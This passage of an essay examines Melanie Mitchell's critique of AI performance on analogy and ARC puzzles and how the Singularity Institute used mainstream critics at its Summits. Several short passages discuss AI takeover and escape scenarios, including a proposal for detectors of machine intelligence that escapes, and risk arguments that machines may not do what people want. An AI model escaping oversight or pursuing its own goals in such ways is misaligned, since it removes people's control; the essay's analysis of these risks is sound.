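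Nobody can prove that *wyz* is correct, but many people find it the most satisfying answer once they see it. To reach it, a solver has to pick out the relationship that matters, notice that the obvious rule fails, and change several ideas together so they still fit. Mitchell calls such a change "conceptual slippage" in her dissertation.

Copycat usually answered *xyd* and occasionally found *wyz*. It ran many small processes that proposed, partly at random, ways of describing the letters, and an idea such as "opposite" became easier to use when other parts of the puzzle suggested it. Hofstadter and Mitchell had given it "opposite," "next" and its other concepts by hand. It modeled how a mind might stretch concepts it already has, but it couldn't learn new ones. In slides for a later talk with the same title as her Summit talk, Mitchell called forming concepts and using them fluidly the most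 important open problem in AI.

### Performance without understanding

Mitchell's case against early dates for human-level AI runs roughly as follows:

1. People understand a situation through concepts that they can stretch, by analogy, to cases unlike any they have met.
2. AI systems often get correct answers from narrower patterns that happen to fit the training data or the test.
3. Those patterns fail when a situation changes in ways that would not bother a person.
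4. Human-level intelligence requires coping with an unlimited variety of such changes.
5. High test scores therefore don't show that a machine is close to human level.

The main reply to Mitchell is that a machine may perform at human level without understanding anything in her sense. With enough narrow patterns, it might handle nearly every situation it encounters. If its lack of humanlike concepts never affects what it does, that lack won't stop it from designing a better machine. Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior, so his argument would then be unaffected.

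If the lack affects what the machine does, researchers can measure the effect and see whether it is shrinking. Mitchell has spent much of the past few years doing that. Her skepticism differs from Searle's because no test of behavior could settle his objection.

### Why she expected a long wait

In a 2018 essay for The New York Times, Mitchell was certain that two forecasts about AI would turn out wrong. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Facebook would try to outperform humans at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within five to ten years, and Shane Legg of DeepMind had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mind Matters' *Machines just don't do meaning* (2018) quotes both forecasts.

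Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, emphasizes common sense. *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, a Preposterous Universe podcast about the book, gives examples that people rarely state because everyone knows them, such as that tables are solid and that a tree won't walk across the street. On when human-level AI will arrive, Mitchell's book quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's joking advice to take your estimate, double it, triple it and quadruple it. Mitchell plainly thought the usual estimates were far too short. She attended the 2014 Google meeting where Hofstadter said he was terrified, but she did not share his fear.

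She explained why forecasters go wrong in a 2021 paper, "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think," which describes four fallacies:

- **Progress on a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence.** She borrowed a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon.
- **What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.** Hans Moravec had pointed out that the reverse is often true.
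- **A machine has the ability that its programmers named.** Researchers who call a test "reading comprehension" may start to believe that a program with a high score comprehends what it reads. Drew McDermott had complained about such names in the 1970s.
- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell thought it might depend on having a body.

The points about easy tasks and misleading names have held up well. AI systems now prove theorems, while home robots have made as little progress as Brooks expected. The other two points look weaker. Predicting the next word is a very narrow task, yet training on it produced wide-ranging language models that have no body. This approach got much further than Mitchell expected, and the resulting models also count against Tooby's and Pinker's arguments.

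### The Munk debate

In June 2023 Mitchell took part in a Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. She and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it does not, against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had spoken at the 2011 Summit. About two-thirds of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate, and slightly fewer did after it.

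Mitchell argued that the disaster scenarios were speculation and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. She also doubted that a machine could be intelligent enough to outwit humanity yet fail to understand what people wanted from it. Pinker makes the same argument about paper clips, and the same reply applies.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with her own research. She has shown repeatedly that a system can score very well without the concepts a person would use. A very capable machine may therefore lack common sense about human wishes. A powerful machine with only a shallow grasp of what people mean seems more worrying than one that understands them.

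### Right answers, wrong rules

Mitchell used letter puzzles as an early test of language models. In 2023, a group of researchers found that GPT-3 matched people on them. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then changed the puzzles, for example by shuffling the alphabet. People coped with the changes, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse.

Most of her recent experiments use colored grids. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Mitchell helped create a simpler version, ConceptARC, with 480 puzzles about 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside." In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the puzzles she gave it.

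Two years later, Mitchell and her colleagues gave the puzzles to three newer models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025). OpenAI's o3 got 77.1 percent right when it received the grids as numbers, compared with 73 percent for people, who saw pictures. The researchers also asked for the rule in words and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. The table shows the results when the models could also write and run code.

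| Solver | Correct, grids as numbers | Correct, grids as pictures | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% |

For the models, the last column covers only the number version. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by color number, and delete the first two. This rule worked on the examples, but the numbers assigned to the colors were arbitrary, and Gemini got the new grid wrong.

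People might also have used the numbers if given them, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they dispute a specific inference, from high scores on the number version to humanlike reasoning. That is a good reply, but the comparison with people is still rough, partly because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave for correct answers.

With pictures, by contrast, o3's score understated what it had grasped. It stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent.

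### Five ways to test one rule

By 2026 the best models had nearly solved the original ARC puzzles, and Chollet's group had released two harder sets. Mitchell returned to the original puzzles to test whether a model that solves one can do anything else with the rule behind it. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models to write a program for each rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backward from a result to a possible starting grid.

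On 400 public puzzles, the models produced the correct grid 63 to 89 percent of the time but passed all five tests only 21 to 58 percent of the time. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five only 1 to 8 percent of the time.

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, as in Norvig's example of the five-digit answer. A solver that is likely to pass each test is much less likely to pass all five. The models passed all five more often than multiplying their scores on the separate tests would predict, because a model that passed one test on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others. More importantly, nobody has measured how often people pass all five. The team showed each new puzzle to two or three colleagues and kept it if at least one of them produced the correct grid, but didn't give those colleagues the other tests. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning settings. The experiment is good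 evidence that one correct grid overstates what a model can do with a rule, but it can't show how far the models fall short of people.

The researchers looked at cases in which a model had written a correct program for the rule but failed another test. On the public puzzles, the model's wrong answer agreed with its program only 21 percent of the time. In most of these cases, the model had stated the right rule but failed to follow it.

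This could mean that the model never understood the rule, or that it understood the rule but applied it carelessly, as people do when they add up a bill wrong. A smaller experiment partly supports the second explanation. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed every test, running each of the five different tests once exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, while running a single kind of test five times exposed one in 20.2 percent. So most of the failures would have shown up even if the kind of question had stayed the same. I suspect that much of what these tests detect is unreliability, which matters a great deal in practice but is a less dramatic finding than an inability to grasp meaning.

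Two of Mitchell's co-authors also worked on a study that looked inside the models. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the freely downloadable models they tried got 63 percent of the grids right, but got all ten right on only 23 percent of the puzzles. That sounds damning until one works out what guessing with the same success rate would achieve:

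0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent

The model therefore had a firm hold on some rules and a weak one on others.

Mondorf and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity on sets of three puzzles, two that required the same operation (such as recoloring or moving an object) and one that required a different operation. The activity for the two that shared an operation was more alike about 73 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar, the figure barely fell. This is evidence that the model forms abstractions that carry over from one puzzle to another, although the study doesn't show that the model uses them to find its answers.

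### What the mathematics shows

While Mitchell was testing models on colored grids, other models were solving famous math problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November also used AI. At the 2012 Summit, Armstrong had given that proof as an example of an insight that nobody could schedule.

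These results are harder to explain away than a test score. A bad rule can produce the right grid by luck, as some of o3's did, but a proof has to hold in every case it covers, so a trick that works on only a few examples will fail when checked. Either a machine can do some of the most abstract work without understanding in Mitchell's sense, or it has a kind of understanding that her tests do not detect. Both possibilities weaken the idea that machines must cross a barrier before they can match people.

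Her findings about unreliability fit the mathematics quite well, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that it had solved or made progress on 372, or about 9 percent. That success rate is acceptable in mathematics, where a failed attempt does little harm and other people or computers can check the successful ones, but not in driving or nursing.

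The barrier of meaning is a limited guide to whether an intelligence explosion could happen, because much of the work of improving AI is writing programs and running experiments, where a machine can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Mitchell's argument is much stronger for jobs in which each mistake matters and nobody can list in advance what might go wrong.

### What she has conceded

Mitchell made her most important concession in a 2023 paper with David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute. They allowed that language models might have a different form of understanding from humans, and that different kinds of understanding might suit different problems. This makes the reply about performance easier to accept, because a machine that understands in its own way might not need to cross Rota's barrier. The 2025 ConceptARC study adds that unhumanlike reasoning can be useful,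 for example in finding patterns in proteins.

She still holds that machines need humanlike concepts to work well with people, explain themselves, and cope with unfamiliar situations. She also denies that high scores settle the matter. Beger and colleagues write in *PotARCin* that even the original ARC should not count as fully solved. Marcus makes similar complaints about reliability, but Mitchell's experiments are more useful for judging the claim. They show where a model fails, and sometimes that it has grasped more than its score suggests.

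Her confidence about dates has held up less well. In 2018 Mitchell had good reasons to doubt Legg's forecast of human-level AI in the mid-2020s, but not to be certain that it would fail. The mid-2020s have arrived, and whether Legg was right depends on what counts as human level. A machine that settles an 80-year-old conjecture and then breaks a rule it has just written down correctly is above that level in one respect and below it in another.

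## How the Singularity Institute used its mainstream guests

Mitchell was one of the last critics to speak at a Summit while the Institute ran it. For seven years the Institute had invited speakers who thought its central prediction was premature, exaggerated or wrong. Its staff were fairly candid about what they hoped to gain from well-known guests, but mostly in places few outsiders read, such as blog comments, a planning document and an interview with a charity evaluator.

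### "Legitimacy, and so on"

Five weeks before the first Summit, a reader of the life extension blog Fight Aging! complained that the Institute seemed sure the singularity would turn out well. Emerson replied in the comments under the blog's post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that he was not at all confident of that. The Institute wanted to find out whether anyone could build "Friendly AI," a superintelligent machine with values that people could live with. To hire and fund researchers gifted enough for the job, he wrote, it had to develop "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy, and so on."

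Emerson said the purpose of legitimacy was to bring in money and talented people to do the research. He mentioned it in passing, fifth in a list, and wasn't discussing the Summit's guests.

His successors thought much the same. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the Institute. According to his notes, which two of its staff corrected, the interviewees said they were trying to publish in academic journals partly to "improve our prestige" and were also working "to gain more prestigious affiliations."

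The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), published that August, applied this thinking to the Summit. The conference now had "a track record of prestigious speakers," which made it easier to recruit more of them. The plan gave five examples: Kurzweil, Norvig, Hofstadter, Tooby and Stephen Wolfram, creator of the Mathematica software. Norvig and Hofstadter had disputed singularity claims from the stage, and Tooby expected all-purpose AI to remain elusive. Their views made no difference to their value for recruiting, because a scientist deciding whether to accept an invitation would see that Hofstadter had spoken there but might never learn what he had said.

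The plan listed three reasons to keep running the Summit: it spread the Institute's message, raised funds, and sometimes brought top researchers to work on AI risk. It didn't list hearing objections, although a document written partly for donors might well leave that out.

Money was the smallest of these benefits. In 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009), so some 800 people would have paid about $400,000 at full price. But Murray's group told Karnofsky that the Summit was only slightly "revenue-positive," and the plan described it as just beginning to make a profit, so the event probably cost nearly as much as it earned.

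### A Stanford event

The Fight Aging! blogger called the Institute the "principal driving force" behind the first Summit. Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate, because the Summit was "a Stanford event" that the university's Symbolic Systems Program was organizing and the Institute was co-sponsoring.

Stanford was involved in the event, which had a Stanford web address and used the university's main auditorium. Todd Davies, associate director of the Symbolic Systems program, helped introduce it. But Symbolic Systems is a teaching program for undergraduates and master's students, and hosting a public discussion did not commit the university to a view of the singularity. Davies was careful not to imply that it did. In the press release that Yudkowsky circulated, he said that some people considered the singularity "unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable." Upcoming's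 public listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, also called the idea controversial.

The Institute and its allies had a larger part in the event than Emerson's correction suggests. Emerson was the first media contact listed on the press release, and he and Thiel moderated the event. Besides the Institute, the co-sponsors were Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a student transhumanist club, a design studio and a biotechnology company. A year later Emerson said he had created the Summit, and by 2011 the Institute was calling it "our annual conference."

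These statements don't contradict each other, since one organization can think up an event and another can host it. Still, Emerson stressed the university's role when a little-known nonprofit had the most to gain from it. He may just have been particular about credit, since in the same email he objected that the blogger had given him too much credit for winning Thiel's support, some of which he thought belonged to Yudkowsky's work.

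The press release also shows that most of the program started from the assumption that Hofstadter, the skeptic the organizers had invited, was wrong. It listed a question for each of nine speakers, and only Hofstadter's was about how likely a takeover by superminds was. Kurzweil's question was whether the singularity would be gradual or rapid, Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit, and the nanotechnology advocate Christine Peterson's was how to get humanity through it safely.

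### Names without opinions

Dharmendra Modha, who spoke at the 2008 Summit, had copied the Institute's announcement of the 2007 Summit onto his blog. In it, the Institute promised "17 leading thinkers to address and debate" a historic opportunity to shape advanced AI. "Debate" was a fair word, because the organizers gave critics two of the best places on the program, with Brooks opening the first day and Norvig the second.

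The publicity for 2009 was more one-sided. In a July press release, the Singularity Institute (2009) promised the world's "most eminent experts" on forecasting, consciousness and several other subjects. It introduced Chalmers as one of the world's foremost philosophers and Marcus by his positions at New York University. It also listed the psychologist Philip Tetlock as the author of *Expert Political Judgment*. The book's main finding is that experts are poor at long-range political forecasting and often do worse than a simple extrapolation. The press release didn't mention this finding, which made the book an odd credential for a conference whose best-known speaker had dated the singularity to about 2045. MIRI's archive has no talk by Tetlock, so he may not have appeared.

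Reporters tended to treat the speakers as a group. Forbes, for example, listed Chalmers with Kurzweil and Thiel as "well-known tech soothsayers". The label fit Chalmers poorly, because his argument allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive.

MIRI's Summit page still lists fifteen past speakers, starting with Kurzweil. It includes Hofstadter, Brooks and Norvig but doesn't mention that they disagreed with him. With Shermer and Hanson, a third of those listed had publicly disputed some singularity claim. Horgan, who made the harshest attack, is missing, but so are Yudkowsky and the rest of the Institute's staff. Most conferences advertise their speakers this way, without summarizing their opinions, but a stranger who sees these names under the word "Singularity" will probably assume that most of them believe in it.

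The Institute's use of Jaron Lanier, a critic who was not a guest, is harder to excuse. In a 2010 New York Times article, Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, attacked these ideas, which he considered a new religion, and wrote that they had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley." In the letter that opens the strategic plan, the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, quoted that sentence as evidence that the movement was growing and left out Lanier's criticism.

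### Hanson's complaint

Robin Hanson wrote *Singularity PR Dupes?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, shortly before he was due to speak at the 2009 Summit. He suspected that the organizers hoped to gain credibility for their claims from credible people who never discussed them. The program included many distinguished people who would be giving talks on their usual topics. By his count, only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the Institute's Anna Salamon would directly address the main controversies, all three in favor. Hanson expected to be the only speaker even partly against, and only in passing, since his subject was how society identifies experts.

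He was mostly right about that year, though he had missed Chalmers, who did address them. The only talk in the archive with "critics" in its title is "Critics of the singularity," in which Kurzweil, a believer in the singularity, argued that the critics were wrong.

Hanson asked how effective this strategy was, how fair it was, and how much accepting an invitation to speak suggests agreement with the event's claims. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, apparently an organizer, replied that speaking "implies little or no agreement regarding claims" but strongly implies that the organizers have enough status to invite such people and get them to engage. The commenter also thought that association with high-status people was "necessary but not sufficient" for making an issue mainstream.

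This concedes much of what Hanson suspected, but it is also a good answer to him. A guest who accepts an invitation treats the hosts as worth talking to, but doesn't thereby agree with them. Of sixteen talks by the best-known mainstream guests, seven disputed a singularity claim, seven were about the guest's own work, and only two, by Chalmers and Sejnowski, supported the case, so anyone who took every appearance as an endorsement would have been badly misled. But Hofstadter and Brooks still gave the Institute some respectability, which was worth having, while disagreeing with its predictions.

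Audience members could also judge the Summit separately from the Institute. In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. In the same post, he said he was going to that year's Summit and encouraged others to consider attending.

### Who was missing

Three days before the first Summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, emailed several mailing lists to complain that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines (Hibbard 2006, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*). He had read the statements they had posted on the Summit's website. McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies outright, Kurzweil doubted that any safeguard could contain a greater intelligence, and Yudkowsky, in Hibbard's view, had nothing but contempt for regulation.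 Nick Bostrom, who had written about regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology, was the only one who might raise it.

Hibbard wanted treaties on intelligent weapons, like those on nuclear and chemical weapons, and a public movement to support them. He could not understand why the organizers had left out James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Somebody suggested that Hibbard send questions to the Summit, and he sent two messages. Hughes (2006) replied the same day under the same subject line, agreeing that regulation had received "too little attention." Hughes favored moderate rules partly because they might prevent calls for a complete ban.

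Hibbard expected superhuman machines but disagreed with the organizers about who should control them, so a program could balance believers against doubters and still leave out his position. Regulation has since become one of the main subjects of debate about AI.

The organizers filled the gap a year later with a talk by Hughes (2007) at the second Summit, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* Hughes proposed requiring a license for dangerous mental powers, as for driving a car. He said that perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level, and that some kinds might have to be banned. He wanted security agencies to build detectors for machine intelligence that escapes or evolves on its own. As a warning, he described the Storm Worm, malicious software that had reportedly taken over as many as two million computers and was attacking researchers who tried to study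 it.

He was also blunt about his hosts' movement. He had studied religious history and thought its believers had inherited a habit of assuming that whatever came would be good. When pressed, they would admit that it might be a catastrophe but still say "full speed ahead". He made fun of the hope that "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab would solve all the world's problems. The Institute was proposing to do something similar. The organizers also put him on stage with Kurzweil for a discussion and published a recording and transcript of his talk.

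There is no evidence that Hibbard's email led to the invitation. Hughes was also a fairly safe choice, since he was a transhumanist who thought greater-than-human machines very likely within fifty years. The Summit invited fewer academics who rejected the whole idea. Another commenter on Hanson's post, who seems to have been paid by the Institute, said he would like more thoughtful academic critics but didn't think they existed in substantial numbers. IEEE Spectrum had found several for a special report a year earlier. Horgan and Zorpette came to the Summit from that report, but the archive doesn't include Jones, Nordmann and Arnold, who also wrote for it, or the philosophers Searle and Dreyfus.

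### What the prestige bought

Karnofsky told Murray's group in 2011 that many impressive people spoke at the Summit, "but few explicitly endorse your mission." He said that the more famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the Institute's arguments. In reply, the staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, had found none, and had become a donor. Both men were impressive, but they were investors and entrepreneurs, and the staff named no scientist who had spoken at any of the five Summits held by then.

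Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn that May. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn called the Summit valuable as a place to discuss and spread the Institute's ideas. Karnofsky replied that he saw few of the technical credentials he would expect from people hoping to contribute to AI. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened.

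A year later Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave the lack of impressive endorsements as one of his reasons for not recommending the charity. Given how much was at stake if the Institute was right, he thought it should have been able to persuade more respected people. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had watched both speak at Summits and doubted that either agreed with the Institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation, while the Institute thought AGI would be a catastrophe by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency and strong institutions, but the Institute wanted a theory of how to give a machine the right values.

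In July, Muehlhauser (2012) answered for the Institute in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He admitted that the criticism about endorsements was "generally true" and said that, as far as he knew, the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get any. This is hard to reconcile with what his colleagues had said about prestigious affiliations, unless they had worked to attract famous people without asking for their views.

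He considered Russell and Norvig's textbook better evidence than any celebrity, because it discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's work and left out the larger academic field of machine ethics. This is a fair point about the research, but it does little to support the Summit.

Muehlhauser's list of the Summit's achievements named two people it had brought in: Tomer Kagan, a donor who had joined the Institute's board, and Chalmers, whose paper on the singularity grew out of his invitation. The strategic plan had also credited two Summit speakers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller, with important later work. But Omohundro and Chalmers had taken the idea seriously before they first spoke at the Summit. The Summit seems to have been good at getting sympathetic people to do more, which can be very valuable but is different from winning over doubters.

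Most academics remained unconvinced. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Institute's research looked "weird" to the mainstream, and that the Institute lacked the publications and university credibility of its Oxford ally, the Future of Humanity Institute. He defended the years of publicity by arguing that until more people cared about the problem, the Institute had no way to pay for a serious research team and hardly anyone to hire. He estimated that such a team would need at least a few million dollars a year, while the Institute had been spending about half a million.

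The famous guests helped the Institute get attention, more famous guests, and a few committed supporters, but not scientific endorsement. The anonymous organizer had predicted roughly this in 2009, when he called high-status company "necessary but not sufficient."

### What the organizers took from their critics

There is a strong case that the Institute gave its opponents a fair hearing on stage. Brooks and Norvig had prominent slots, Horgan debated Kurzweil with a moderator who shared Horgan's doubts, and anyone can still download recordings of all of them from MIRI's archive. An organization that only wanted to borrow famous names could have asked these people to talk about robots and search engines. But the publicity fits better with the view that the Institute invited them for their prestige. There is also little sign that the staff later used what the critics had said, which supports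 the same view.

Karnofsky complained that the Institute put a low priority on engaging with people who disagreed with it. In the discussion of *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a reader had urged the staff to debate its strongest critics in public, including Karnofsky, Hanson and the mathematical physicist John Baez. The Institute's side replied that it planned papers that would address many of the objections, but did not want to be "sidetracked" by answering every critic. This was a reasonable worry for an organization with four full-time employees. But the Summit had already done the hard part by bringing the critics to them, and no organizer is known to have credited one of these guests with changing his or her mind.

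The Institute made its clearest concessions to Karnofsky, who never spoke at a Summit. Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism and told him that his complaints were either correct or mistakes that the Institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky printed the comment at the top of his post and counted it in the Institute's favor. The post got 323 points from readers of LessWrong, the Institute's own discussion site, while Muehlhauser's reply got 71. Votes are a crude measure, and the criticism was bigger news than the reply, but Muehlhauser's comment and the votes suggest that the group was willing to hear it was wrong.

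One of Karnofsky's main objections was that the Institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps compares routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He thought an AGI could work the same way, recommending actions and leaving people to carry them out. This, he thought, would be much safer than a machine that acts on its own goals. Muehlhauser answered that powerful tools have hidden dangers too, and that people would have strong reasons to build agents anyway. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be. Muehlhauser was right about the incentives, since AI companies now compete to sell agents.

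Muehlhauser also restated the Institute's case in a way that matters for nearly everything the Summit's critics had said. Many people believed that its mission depended on a sudden leap in machine intelligence. He admitted that this was understandable, given the Institute's name and how much time Yudkowsky had spent arguing for such a leap. But he said the case did not need one, and gave it in four steps:

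1. Machines will eventually do most tasks.
2. They will not necessarily do what people want.
3. There are things people can do to improve the odds that they will.
4. People should start now, because the research may take a long time and few others are doing it.

Brooks and Norvig could accept the first step and still expect a long period of gradual change, as could Hanson, who expected brain emulations to come first. The argument doesn't use Kurzweil's curves, so criticism of them doesn't affect it. A critic who thinks AGI is centuries away can still reject the fourth step, and Pinker would reject the second if it means that machines might turn against people. Muehlhauser still thought a fast transition was possible, for example if there was already enough computing power to run billions of copies of the software when it arrived, but his argument no longer depended on a fast one.

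He worked from an outline he had developed with three other researchers, and he did not say that any Summit speaker had influenced it. Still, the argument is much what one would expect from an organization that had listened to Brooks and Norvig. Hanson's commenters had been joking about a new name since 2009, when one suggested renaming the Summit the "Intelligence Explosion Expo." Within seven months of Muehlhauser's reply, the Institute had given up the conference and dropped "Singularity" from its name.
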